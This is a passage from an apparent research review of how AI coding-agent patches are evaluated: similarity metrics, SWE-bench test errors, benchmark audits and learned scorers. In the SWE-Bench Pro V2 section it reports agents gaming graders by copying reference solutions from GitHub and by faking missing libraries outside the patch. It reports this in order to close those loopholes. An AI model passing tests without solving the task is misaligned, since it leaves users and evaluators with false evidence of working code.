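- They gave the agent the right function, so CodeBLEU had no chance to separate patches in the right place from patches in the wrong one.
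- The only test was the input that caused the crash, and a patch can stop one crash without fixing the fault. On a different set of bugs, Shen and colleagues found that 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash but only 45.3% also passed more thorough tests.

Gruzinov and colleagues report a much more favourable result for short edits. They used HumanEvalFix, a set of 984 small buggy programs in six languages, in which the fix changes about 5% of the code. Nine models attempted each program three times, and 45% of the 26,568 attempts passed the tests. BLEU, CodeBLEU and a normalised edit distance each correlated with passing at about 0.5.

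Gruzinov and colleagues' own metric, Excision Score, reached a correlation of 0.64 with test results. It removes the text that the original, the reference fix and the candidate have in common, then compares what each edit added, kept and deleted. To check the effect of unchanged text, they put 2,000 to 3,000 random characters in front of all three versions and kept the old test results. The correlation fell to about 0.4 for edit distance and about 0.45 for BLEU, while Excision Score was unaffected. On a second dataset, where the edits were larger, the metrics did about equally well.

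A correlation of 0.64 is useful, but it accounts for only about 41% of the variation in test results. The correlation may also be lower among one agent's patches for a single issue. The nine models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4 to models with about a billion parameters, and the weakest probably produced many attempts that were far from a fix, which any similarity metric can distinguish from a working program. Zhang and colleagues had one agent, one known location and only patches that compiled, so their metric had to distinguish nearly right patches from right ones. Training with a method such as GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same issue, also requires these finer distinctions.

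### Averages over many patches

Similarity scores appear to track working code better when researchers average them over many programs. In *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024), average CodeBLEU correlated at 0.92 with the share of programs that passed their tests, but the scores of individual correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose correct patches score 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.75, with a wide spread around both averages. A model that is right 60% of the time will average 0.78, and one that is right 20% of the time will average 0.76. With thousands of patches, this difference is large enough to rank the models correctly, but a score of 0.78 on a single patch is almost no help in judging whether that patch is correct.

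The ranking is reliable only if the models are otherwise alike, because a difference in coding style can easily change the score by more than 0.02. Training on developers' fixes can change a model's style. Macháček, Grishina and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, trained models on about 129,000 Java fixes. They measured similarity on held-out fixes from the same collection and ran tests on three separate benchmarks, counting a bug as repaired if any of ten patches passed.

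| Model, before → after training | CodeBLEU | Exact match | QuixBugs (40 bugs) | HumanEval-Java (163) | Defects4J (219) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-large | 0.01 → 0.43 | 0% → 23% | 2 → 16 | 2 → 47 | 4 → 72 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 0.45 → 0.65 | 0% → 26% | 33 → 15 | 94 → 64 | 72 → 80 |
| StarCoder-3B | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0% → 24% | 32 → 11 | 94 → 37 | 63 → 63 |

CodeT5 could hardly repair anything at first, and its similarity scores and test results improved together. For the two stronger models, similarity rose just as clearly, but the number of repaired bugs fell on two of the three benchmarks. Macháček and colleagues attribute the decline to the similarity scores and test results coming from different bugs, so the comparison doesn't prove that CodeBLEU was wrong about the held-out fixes. Still, a developer who watched only the similarity scores would have missed a large loss of ability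 on other bugs.

### The size of an edit

Edit distance has a clearer use once tests have shown that a patch works. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) study models that fix a bug but rewrite far more code than necessary. They inserted one or two small errors into each of 400 working Python functions, so the smallest repair is known to be reversing those errors. In one example, changing a single line is enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both fixes passed all five tests.

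For two versions of a function, let d be the token edit distance divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Zhu and colleagues measure unnecessary editing as

- excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(smallest repair, buggy code)

Three experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of working patches without being told which models wrote them. Excess distance matched the majority's choice of the more readable patch in 94.8% of cases with a clear majority, and its choice of the patch more faithful to the original code in 96.9%. The increase in a complexity count matched the developers' choices only about 70% of the time.

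CodeBLEU sometimes ranks two patches in the opposite order from token edit distance. In two cases that Zhu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o4-mini made a small repair but renamed some variables nearby, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. Token edit distance rated o4-mini's patch as the smaller change, but CodeBLEU rated GPT-4.1's as smaller, because GPT-4.1's rewrite left long runs of the old text intact, while each variable o4-mini renamed broke up such a run. CodeBLEU could also rate a model's patch as a smaller change than the known smallest repair.

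Two common similarity metrics can thus rank the same pair of working patches differently, so a researcher who chooses one also chooses which habits to penalize in an agent. Neither metric shows whether a patch is correct. When Zhu and colleagues had someone inspect 100 working patches with a high excess distance, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes. A small edit can also be wrong, as with Patch C, which breaks something even though it adds only four tokens to the original `last_n` line and the gold patch adds seven.

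### Similarity as a sign of memorisation

A very high similarity score may mean that the agent reproduced the fix from its training data instead of working it out. Language models train on public code, and the gold patch for an old issue is public.

Shen and colleagues built a metric called DiffBLEU to detect this. (An earlier metric with the same name applies BLEU to two diffs.) It has the same four parts as CodeBLEU, but the two text parts compare only the diffs, treat added and removed tokens as different, and ignore comments and the exact content of strings and numbers. The two structural parts compare only the surrounding code that affects the change or depends on it. Each text part has a weight of 0.3, and each structural part has a weight of 0.2.

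Three security researchers labelled 100 pairs of patches as substantially similar or not, and the team used the labels to set a DiffBLEU threshold of 0.75. On another 100 pairs, the researchers had judged all of the pairs above the threshold to be similar, but only 1.1% of those below it. DiffBLEU is therefore good at finding patches that people consider alike, but Shen and colleagues state that a high score does not necessarily mean a patch is correct.

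They applied it to SEC-bench, a set of 300 known security flaws in C and C++ programs. Each model worked once on its own, given the relevant code, and once as an agent with access to the whole repository. They then repeated the measurement for the agents on PatchBench, their own benchmark. To build it, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that the historical fix no longer applied.

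| Model | SEC-bench, model alone | SEC-bench, as an agent | PatchBench, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

The percentages give the share of patches that scored above the 0.75 threshold. On average, about a quarter of the agents' patches for the old flaws closely matched the developers' fix, and almost none did once the code had changed.

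Memorisation is a plausible explanation for why agents' patches resemble the public fixes, but engineers working independently can also write the same bounds check. Agents may match the developers more often than models alone because they can explore the code and test their patches. The drop on PatchBench doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation either, because Shen and colleagues also selected harder flaws for it, whose proper fix lies away from the point of the crash.

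The PatchBench results also show that a patch can work without a high similarity score. The agent with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the 213 tasks under thorough testing, but none of its patches had a similarity score above 0.75. A rule that accepted only patches above that threshold would have rejected all of its successful fixes.

### The location of the fix

Similarity metrics may be most informative about whether a patch changes the right part of the program. A test that checks only for the reported failure can pass a patch that changes the wrong part. Shen and colleagues describe a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler sometimes prepared a function's arguments wrongly, and the program later crashed in the component that runs the compiled code. The developers fixed the compiler, while an agent added a check where the program crashed. The agent's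 patch passed the test, but similar function calls still crashed and others could silently return wrong results.

In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers had made their fix outside the functions listed in the crash report. The agent with GPT-5.6 Sol edited one of the listed functions in 64% of its patches for these tasks and still passed the test. Comparing the location of each patch with that of the developers' fix would have flagged these patches for review without any more test runs.

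A patch that edits a different location from the reference fix is worth checking, but it may still be correct. About 40% of the agents' patches on PatchBench have a DiffBLEU score of 0 because they edit entirely different places from the reference fix, and a bug that passes through several functions can often be fixed correctly in more than one of them. SWE-Bench+, an audit of patches that passed the SWE-bench tests, also found correct patches that differ from the reference fix.

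## Where test verdicts go wrong

Tests can accept a correct fix in an unexpected place, but they still accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. A test suite accepts a wrong patch if no test uses an input on which the patch fails, and it rejects a correct one if a test requires something that isn't in the issue. Researchers have counted both errors, but some looked only at tasks they already had reason to suspect, so a reported error rate means little unless the reader knows how the sample was chosen.

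### Wrong patches that pass

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined all 251 SWE-agent patches whose logs showed every test passing. SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, led the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch and the issue, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
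| Issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 33% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 13% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 15% |
| Change in the wrong file or function | 9 | 4% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 6% |

By this count, 78 of the patches that passed the tests, or 31%, were faulty. Another 82 patches were copied from solutions given in the issue. Those patches may well be correct, so they should pass the tests, but they are poor evidence that the agent can fix bugs. Without them, 78 of the remaining 169 patches, or 46%, were faulty.

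In the paper's best-known result, the agent's resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests account for only part of that fall. The lower figure also excludes the leaked solutions and 35 patches whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Removing only the 78 faulty patches from the 251 leaves 173, or 7.5% of the 2,294 issues. On SWE-bench Verified, Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

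Some of these judgements are open to question, because the team used the gold patch as its standard. One patch labelled "incorrect" makes a Django set reversible. The paper says the gold patch reverses the underlying dictionary and the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, so their outputs differ. But reversing a Python dictionary returns its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described should behave identically. The judgement is clearer for a patch labelled "incomplete", which leaves out the gold patch's handling of the error Python raises when a thread has no event loop (the part of a program that schedules asynchronous work).

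Running two patches side by side is a more reliable way to find differences. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, did this for 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed, which is how Patch C passed in the `last_n` example, so they first ran all of each project's test files. After excluding flaky tests and tests that only check coding conventions, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data and failed a test of the matching decoding function in another file.

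To find errors that no existing test would catch, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It writes tests on which the agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently:

1. Run the project's tests on both patched versions, and record which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. Choose up to ten functions that existing tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code.
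3. Give a language model both patches, the function and examples of how tests reach it. Ask for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
4. If a test fails with both patches, return the results to the model and let it repair the test, up to twice.
5. Run each remaining test 20 times per patch. Keep it if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

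PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. One of them was for a bug in SymPy. When automatic simplification was off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error saying that the coordinates were imaginary. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff generated a test with such a point, and the agent's patch failed it.

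A difference in behaviour does not prove that a patch is wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and found 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue did not specify how the code should behave. In one case, a user could not save a Matplotlib figure to a file. Both patches fixed this, but only the gold patch kept the figure's drawing surface available after reloading. The issue did not specify whether it should be available.

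Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, by extrapolating from the 22 wrong patches and adding those that only the full set of developer tests had caught. These errors inflate the three agents' resolve rates by an average of 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give 31%, and the true share could be higher still because PatchDiff can miss differences.

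These agents are old. GPT-4 resolved about one issue in eight on the full SWE-bench, and the three agents in the PatchDiff study resolved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified. A smaller share of a stronger agent's passing patches may be wrong. But the test suites still miss some errors, and any agent will get credit for a wrong patch that the tests don't catch.

### Correct patches that fail

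A false reject often starts with a test that the labelling procedure treats as perfectly good. Suppose the developers of `last_n` had added one more test:

```python
def test_negative():
    assert last_n([1, 2, 3], -1) == []
```

For n = −1 the original code returns [2, 3] and the gold patch returns an empty list, so the harness labels this test fail-to-pass. But the issue reported only n = 0, and a reasonable engineer could write `return items[-n:] if n != 0 else []`. That patch fixes the reported bug and doesn't change the behavior for negative n, yet the harness would reject it.

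OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how common such tests are among difficult tasks. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench issues and keeping 500. For the audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

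The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the gold patch introduced and the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. SWE-bench's filter for import errors should have removed tasks like this one. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the issue did not describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one of them, so agents that fixed only that issue failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

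OpenAI found that 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited were faulty, but the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. It audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and a test that rejects correct patches makes failure much more likely. If 50 of 500 tasks (10%) had impossible tests and a model solved 80% of the others, it would fail 90 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones, so 36% of the tasks it failed would be faulty.

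If the audit's reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) have serious faults. If no agent could solve any of those tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. OpenAI put the best published score at 80.9%. The audit provides no comparable estimate of false accepts, because tests that accept wrong patches make tasks easier, and OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

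Contamination makes the effect of these faults harder to predict. A model that saw the gold patch in training can pass a test even when the issue alone gives too little information to pass it, so a false reject can lower the score of a model that has not memorised the fix while leaving a contaminated model's score unchanged. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

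METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of false rejects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%), though with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Maintainers also had to be willing to merge a patch for it to count as a false reject, so a working patch in poor style would not have counted. The two results also measure different things, because METR sampled failed patches, many of which were wrong, while OpenAI looked for faults in tasks that a strong model kept failing.

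After its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and more detailed instructions. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and agents' attempts. In one review, agents investigated each flagged task inside its repository and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

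This estimate is closer to a rate for the whole benchmark because the filter examined all 731 tasks, though it would still miss any faults in the 445 that passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the full set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's "broken" also includes tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An incomplete fix can pass such tests, so the 30% combines both types of error and is not a false-reject rate.

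The same faults appear in training data. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project on training coding agents, used a model to probe the tests of its training tasks. In one task, the issue was that a program's help message left out an option. The model added the option to the text that `usage()` prints and confirmed that the message now showed it. The patch still failed the tests because they required `usage()` to return the text as well. An agent that wrote this correct patch in training would get no reward.

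### How the two errors combine

False accepts raise a benchmark score and false rejects lower it, so the score can be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong. Let t be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, a the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, and r the share of correct patches that they reject. Then

- measured resolve rate = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

Plausible values are 20% for a, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, and 10% for r, the share of correct patches that they reject. The PatchDiff study gives some idea of a. Its three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 877 passed and 623 failed. If all the failing patches and between 11% and 31% of the passing ones were wrong, the tests accepted between about 13% and 30% of all wrong patches. The value for r is more of a guess, since a faulty task does not necessarily reject every correct patch.

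For an agent that writes 1,000 patches, of which 600 are correct, the tests accept 540 correct patches and 80 wrong ones.

- precision = 540 / 620 = 87%
- recall = 540 / 600 = 90%

The measured resolve rate is 62%, only two points above the true value, although 140 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The error is larger for weaker and stronger agents:

| Correct patches per 1,000 | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Measured resolve rate | Precision | Recall |
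|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 160 | 34% | 53% | 90% |
| 600 | 540 | 80 | 62% | 87% | 90% |
| 900 | 810 | 20 | 83% | 98% | 90% |

At these rates, test scores are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones, and the gap between the weakest and strongest shrinks from 70 points to 49. As agents improve, they write fewer wrong patches that could pass and more correct patches that could fail. This may help explain why studies from 2024 and 2025 focused mostly on wrong patches that pass, while the 2026 audits focused more on correct patches that fail.

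The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for every agent, which is unlikely. A stronger agent's wrong patches are probably closer to correct and so harder for tests to catch. False rejects also cluster in particular tasks, and rerunning the agent does not help when a task has an impossible test.

### Requirements that the tests leave out

A patch can fix the reported bug and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In one pull request for Pydantic, a Python library that checks data, a contributor added a way to leave certain fields out of the output. It worked, but a reviewer pointed out that it changed a public format that other programs relied on. The contributor switched to adding a new parameter, though both versions would pass a test of the new feature.

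In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned review comments like this one into 303 tasks from 75 Python projects. They used a language model to extract a requirement from a real comment, find another project where it made sense, and insert a bug there. Every task has one set of tests for the bug, another for the requirement, and two reference patches. One patch fixes the bug but breaks the requirement, which shows that the two sets of tests measure different things. The other fixes the bug and meets the requirement, which shows that the task is possible. In a task based on the data library pandas, for example, saving an unsupported type of data should raise an error instead of silently continuing. The additional requirement is for the error message to name the type.

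Four models attempted each task once, with the requirement included in their instructions. Of the 644 patches that passed the tests for the bug, 221 (34%) broke the requirement.

| Model | Fixed the bug | Broke the requirement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 | 54% |

When He and colleagues left the requirement out of the instructions, about 49% of the patches that fixed the bug violated the requirement. Stating it therefore helped, but GPT-5.4-mini then fixed the bug in only 62% of tasks, compared with 72% when the requirement was left out. With a single attempt per task, part of that difference could be chance.

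These results show that an agent can ignore a written instruction and still pass the functional tests, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural fix could pass the first set of tests and fail the second, so this mistake was possible in every task. Many real issues include no such instruction, or already have a test for it.

In METR's main experiment, four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed patches for real issues, 265 of which had passed the tests and 31 of which had failed. Five models had written the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason.

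The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the gold patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in their standards, and a project's standards change over time. METR therefore divided the models' results by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

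Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so they were false accepts by the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These should not count as test errors, because functional tests are not meant to catch such problems. Poor code quality was a more common problem for GPT-5 than for Anthropic's models.

The experiment was also harder on the agents than normal development. A human contributor can revise a patch after a review, but each agent had only one attempt. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, although they knew the patches had passed tests. They may also have recognised some of the gold patches, which would raise the 68% baseline and make the models look worse by comparison. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

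### Graders that also read the code

Some newer benchmarks try to measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch, without needing a maintainer for each one. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe such a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote down what they would check when reviewing a solution. The grader uses several methods for these checks:

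| Question | How the grader answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests |
| Does it break the build or existing features? | Runs the project's own commands and checks that they succeed |
| Are the agent's own tests useful? | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| Does it change only what is necessary? | Checks which files changed and how many lines, and sometimes asks a model whether the change stays in the right part of a file |
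| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | Asks a language model to compare the patch with the maintainer's written criteria |

Each check in FrontierCode is either a blocker, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it, or a weighted measure of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the checks it passes. A patch can therefore pass every test and still score 0 because it changed too many files. The limit on changed files is a static metric and the model's review is a learned scorer, so FrontierCode combines tests with both other types of signal.

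The verdict on one of its tasks depends on the maintainer's judgement. The agent must add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it for all warnings. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as the maintainer's preferred version, but the grader rejects it because the first line would be separated from the rest if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output. This is a false reject if correctness means current behaviour, but the maintainer would consider the risk of separation a good reason not to merge.

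In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on that version.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how accurate the grader is. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as a lower false-accept rate than SWE-bench Pro's and in another as a reduction in both false accepts and false rejects. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so independent researchers cannot check the verdicts. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info".

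Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses a similar combination and counts what it calls tasteful solves. A patch must pass both fixed tests and tests that an agent writes for it, and must reach minimum scores for code quality, adherence to the project's practices and lack of bloat. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 24.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. A developer who wants to improve an agent would need the separate results, because the total doesn't separate failures caused by code that didn't work from failures caused by code a reviewer would dislike.

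### What repairs can fix

The simplest fix is to run all of a project's tests. This caught 7.8% of the passing patches in the PatchDiff study and needs no new tests, though someone has to exclude flaky tests and those that only check layout. It would have missed half of the 22 wrong patches that Wang and colleagues confirmed by hand. Generated tests can find more if they target the differences between two patches. On the 133 patches where the researchers could compare tools, PatchDiff exposed a difference in 56, while two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, exposed none. But PatchDiff needs a gold patch, and for most of the differences it found, even a person reading the issue could not tell which behaviour was right.

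Faulty tasks need a different kind of repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. One model compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. Another read the failed attempts of four agent setups and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. The second check flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable patch and the tests reject it. Together, the checks flagged 200 tasks, which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing.

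When the instructions left out something the tests required, the engineers added it, and they removed tasks whose tests were wrong. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then had to solve each revised task from its instructions alone. A final review made smaller changes to many other tasks.

| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
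| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Grading program or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, but this does not mean two-thirds of the original verdicts were wrong. Nearly half of the 480 needed only a change to the grading program or environment, such as running fewer unrelated tests, and many additions to the instructions were a single exact value or name.

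The repairs changed results considerably for some tasks. One task asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample", but the instructions did not mention removing ".app" from "Sample.app". No agent setup had solved the task before the instructions included this rule, but all five systems tried afterward succeeded.

Dan and colleagues also closed several ways of passing without solving the task. Before they blocked internet access, one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. After the block, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Other agents created fake versions of missing software libraries outside the patch, which worked because the grader ran in the same container as the agent. The new grader applies the patch to a clean copy of the project, so such changes disappear.

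Claude Opus 5 resolves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). This is strong evidence that the tests now rarely reject a correct patch, but weak evidence that they rarely accept an incorrect one, because tests that accepted almost anything would also produce scores near 100%. The engineers removed 33 tasks for weak tests but did not write new tests for the others. They did confirm that an empty patch fails every task, but an empty patch is much easier to catch than one that is nearly right.

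Adding requirements to the instructions also makes a task less like a real issue. Snorkel AI gives the example of a SWE-bench Pro task with 6,008 characters of instructions, which name about 39 pieces of code. It compares this with one of its own tasks, which has 639 characters of instructions and names none. When instructions are this short, correct patches will differ in their function names and messages, and a fixed test would reject many of them. So Snorkel AI has an agent write tests to suit each submitted patch, following an expert's recipe. Cognition's grader can use a language model to edit the reference tests, or the code around them, so that they use the names the coding agent chose.

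Tests that adapt in this way should reduce false rejects, but they bring back the risk of false accepts. A model that adjusts a test to fit a patch could remove the check that the patch should fail, and it can write misleading tests in other ways too. Dan and colleagues avoid the risk by never changing a test to match the instructions. Cognition tries to catch the problem beforehand by asking each task's author to try to pass the grader with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then to submit a valid solution that differs from the expected one. For `last_n`, Patch C would suit the first attempt and Patch A the second.

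## Models that judge a patch without running it

A model that can adapt a test to suit a patch can also read the patch and judge it without any test. Learned scorers do this, but most learn what counts as correct from test results, so they still depend on tests for training.

### Training a scorer on test results

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained a scorer with a method that many later teams copied:

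1. Run coding agents on issues that have working tests. Save each rollout, including the issue, the agent's commands, their output and the final patch.
2. Run the tests on each patch. Label the rollout YES if the patch passes and NO if it fails.
3. Discard some failed rollouts so that both labels are equally common.
4. Train a language model to read a rollout and answer with the right label.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the answer can become a graded score:

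- score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.30 and NO a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. The scorer learned from equal numbers of successes and failures, so its scores overstate the chance that a patch is correct when the agent usually fails. For an agent that resolves 20% of issues, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a chance of about 43%, even if the scorer is otherwise perfectly calibrated. This does not change the ranking of patches for the same issue.

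Pan and colleagues trained their scorer on 1,318 successful rollouts and as many failed ones. Their agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt at each. The resolve rate rose to 29.8% when the scorer chose among 8 patches for each issue, and to 32.0% with 16 patches. A perfect choice among the 16 would have given 42.8%, so the scorer gave about half of the possible gain.

The scorer also needs examples from the agent that it will judge. Some of the training rollouts came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the others from the team's own agent. A scorer trained on both sources reached about 27% with eight patches, while one trained only on the GPT-4o and Claude rollouts stalled at around 22%. (The 27% is lower than the 29.8% above because this comparison updated the model's weights in a different way.)

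Since every label is a test result, the scorer inherits the tests' errors. If Patch C passes the tests, the training data label it a success. One wrong label among thousands probably does little harm. But if the tests rarely cover unusual inputs, the scorer can learn to give high scores to patches that mishandle them.

Test errors also distort the scorer's measured accuracy. In the previous section's worked example, the tests gave the wrong result for 140 of 1,000 patches, so a scorer that classified every patch correctly would match the test results only 86% of the time.

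### Tests and a scorer on the same patches

Jain and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a patch, using a scorer and running generated tests. Their 32-billion-parameter agent attempted each issue in SWE-bench Verified 26 times and produced at least one correct patch for 64.4% of the issues.

To choose a patch using tests, they had their test-writing model produce scripts of ten tests from the issue, without access to the benchmark's hidden tests. They kept the patches that passed the most existing project tests and ranked these by the number of new tests passed. To choose a patch without running tests, they trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer on 5,700 rollouts, half of them successful.

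| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Learned scorer | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Tests and scorer combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among 26 | 64.4% |

The scorer and the tests each levelled off at about 43%, no matter how many more rollouts the agent made. Combining them worked much better because they fail for different reasons.

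Tests often produce ties, since patches that pass the same number of tests get the same score. Jain and colleagues measured how often a generated test separates correct patches from wrong ones. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, their formula is

- distinguishing = 1 if the best result among correct patches differs from the best result among wrong patches, and 0 otherwise

For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests were distinguishing, but the formula is strict. Suppose the candidates for `last_n` are Patches A, B and C, and the tests use n = 0, n = 2 and n = 5. Patch A is correct and passes all three tests. Patch B fails only the first, and Patch C fails only the third. By the formula, none of the tests is distinguishing, because at least one wrong patch passes each of them, yet together they single out Patch A. A low rate therefore shows that individual tests are weak, but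 the whole set may still be useful.

Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails it. If a test writer misread the `last_n` issue and expected the whole list for n = 0, Patch B would pass the test and Patch A would fail. Toxic tests were rare overall, but for a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests.

The scorer rarely produces ties, but it can respond to things other than the quality of the patch. To investigate this, Jain and colleagues trained versions that saw less of the rollout:

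| What the scorer read | Accuracy | Issues resolved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record of the agent's work | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's stated reasoning | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

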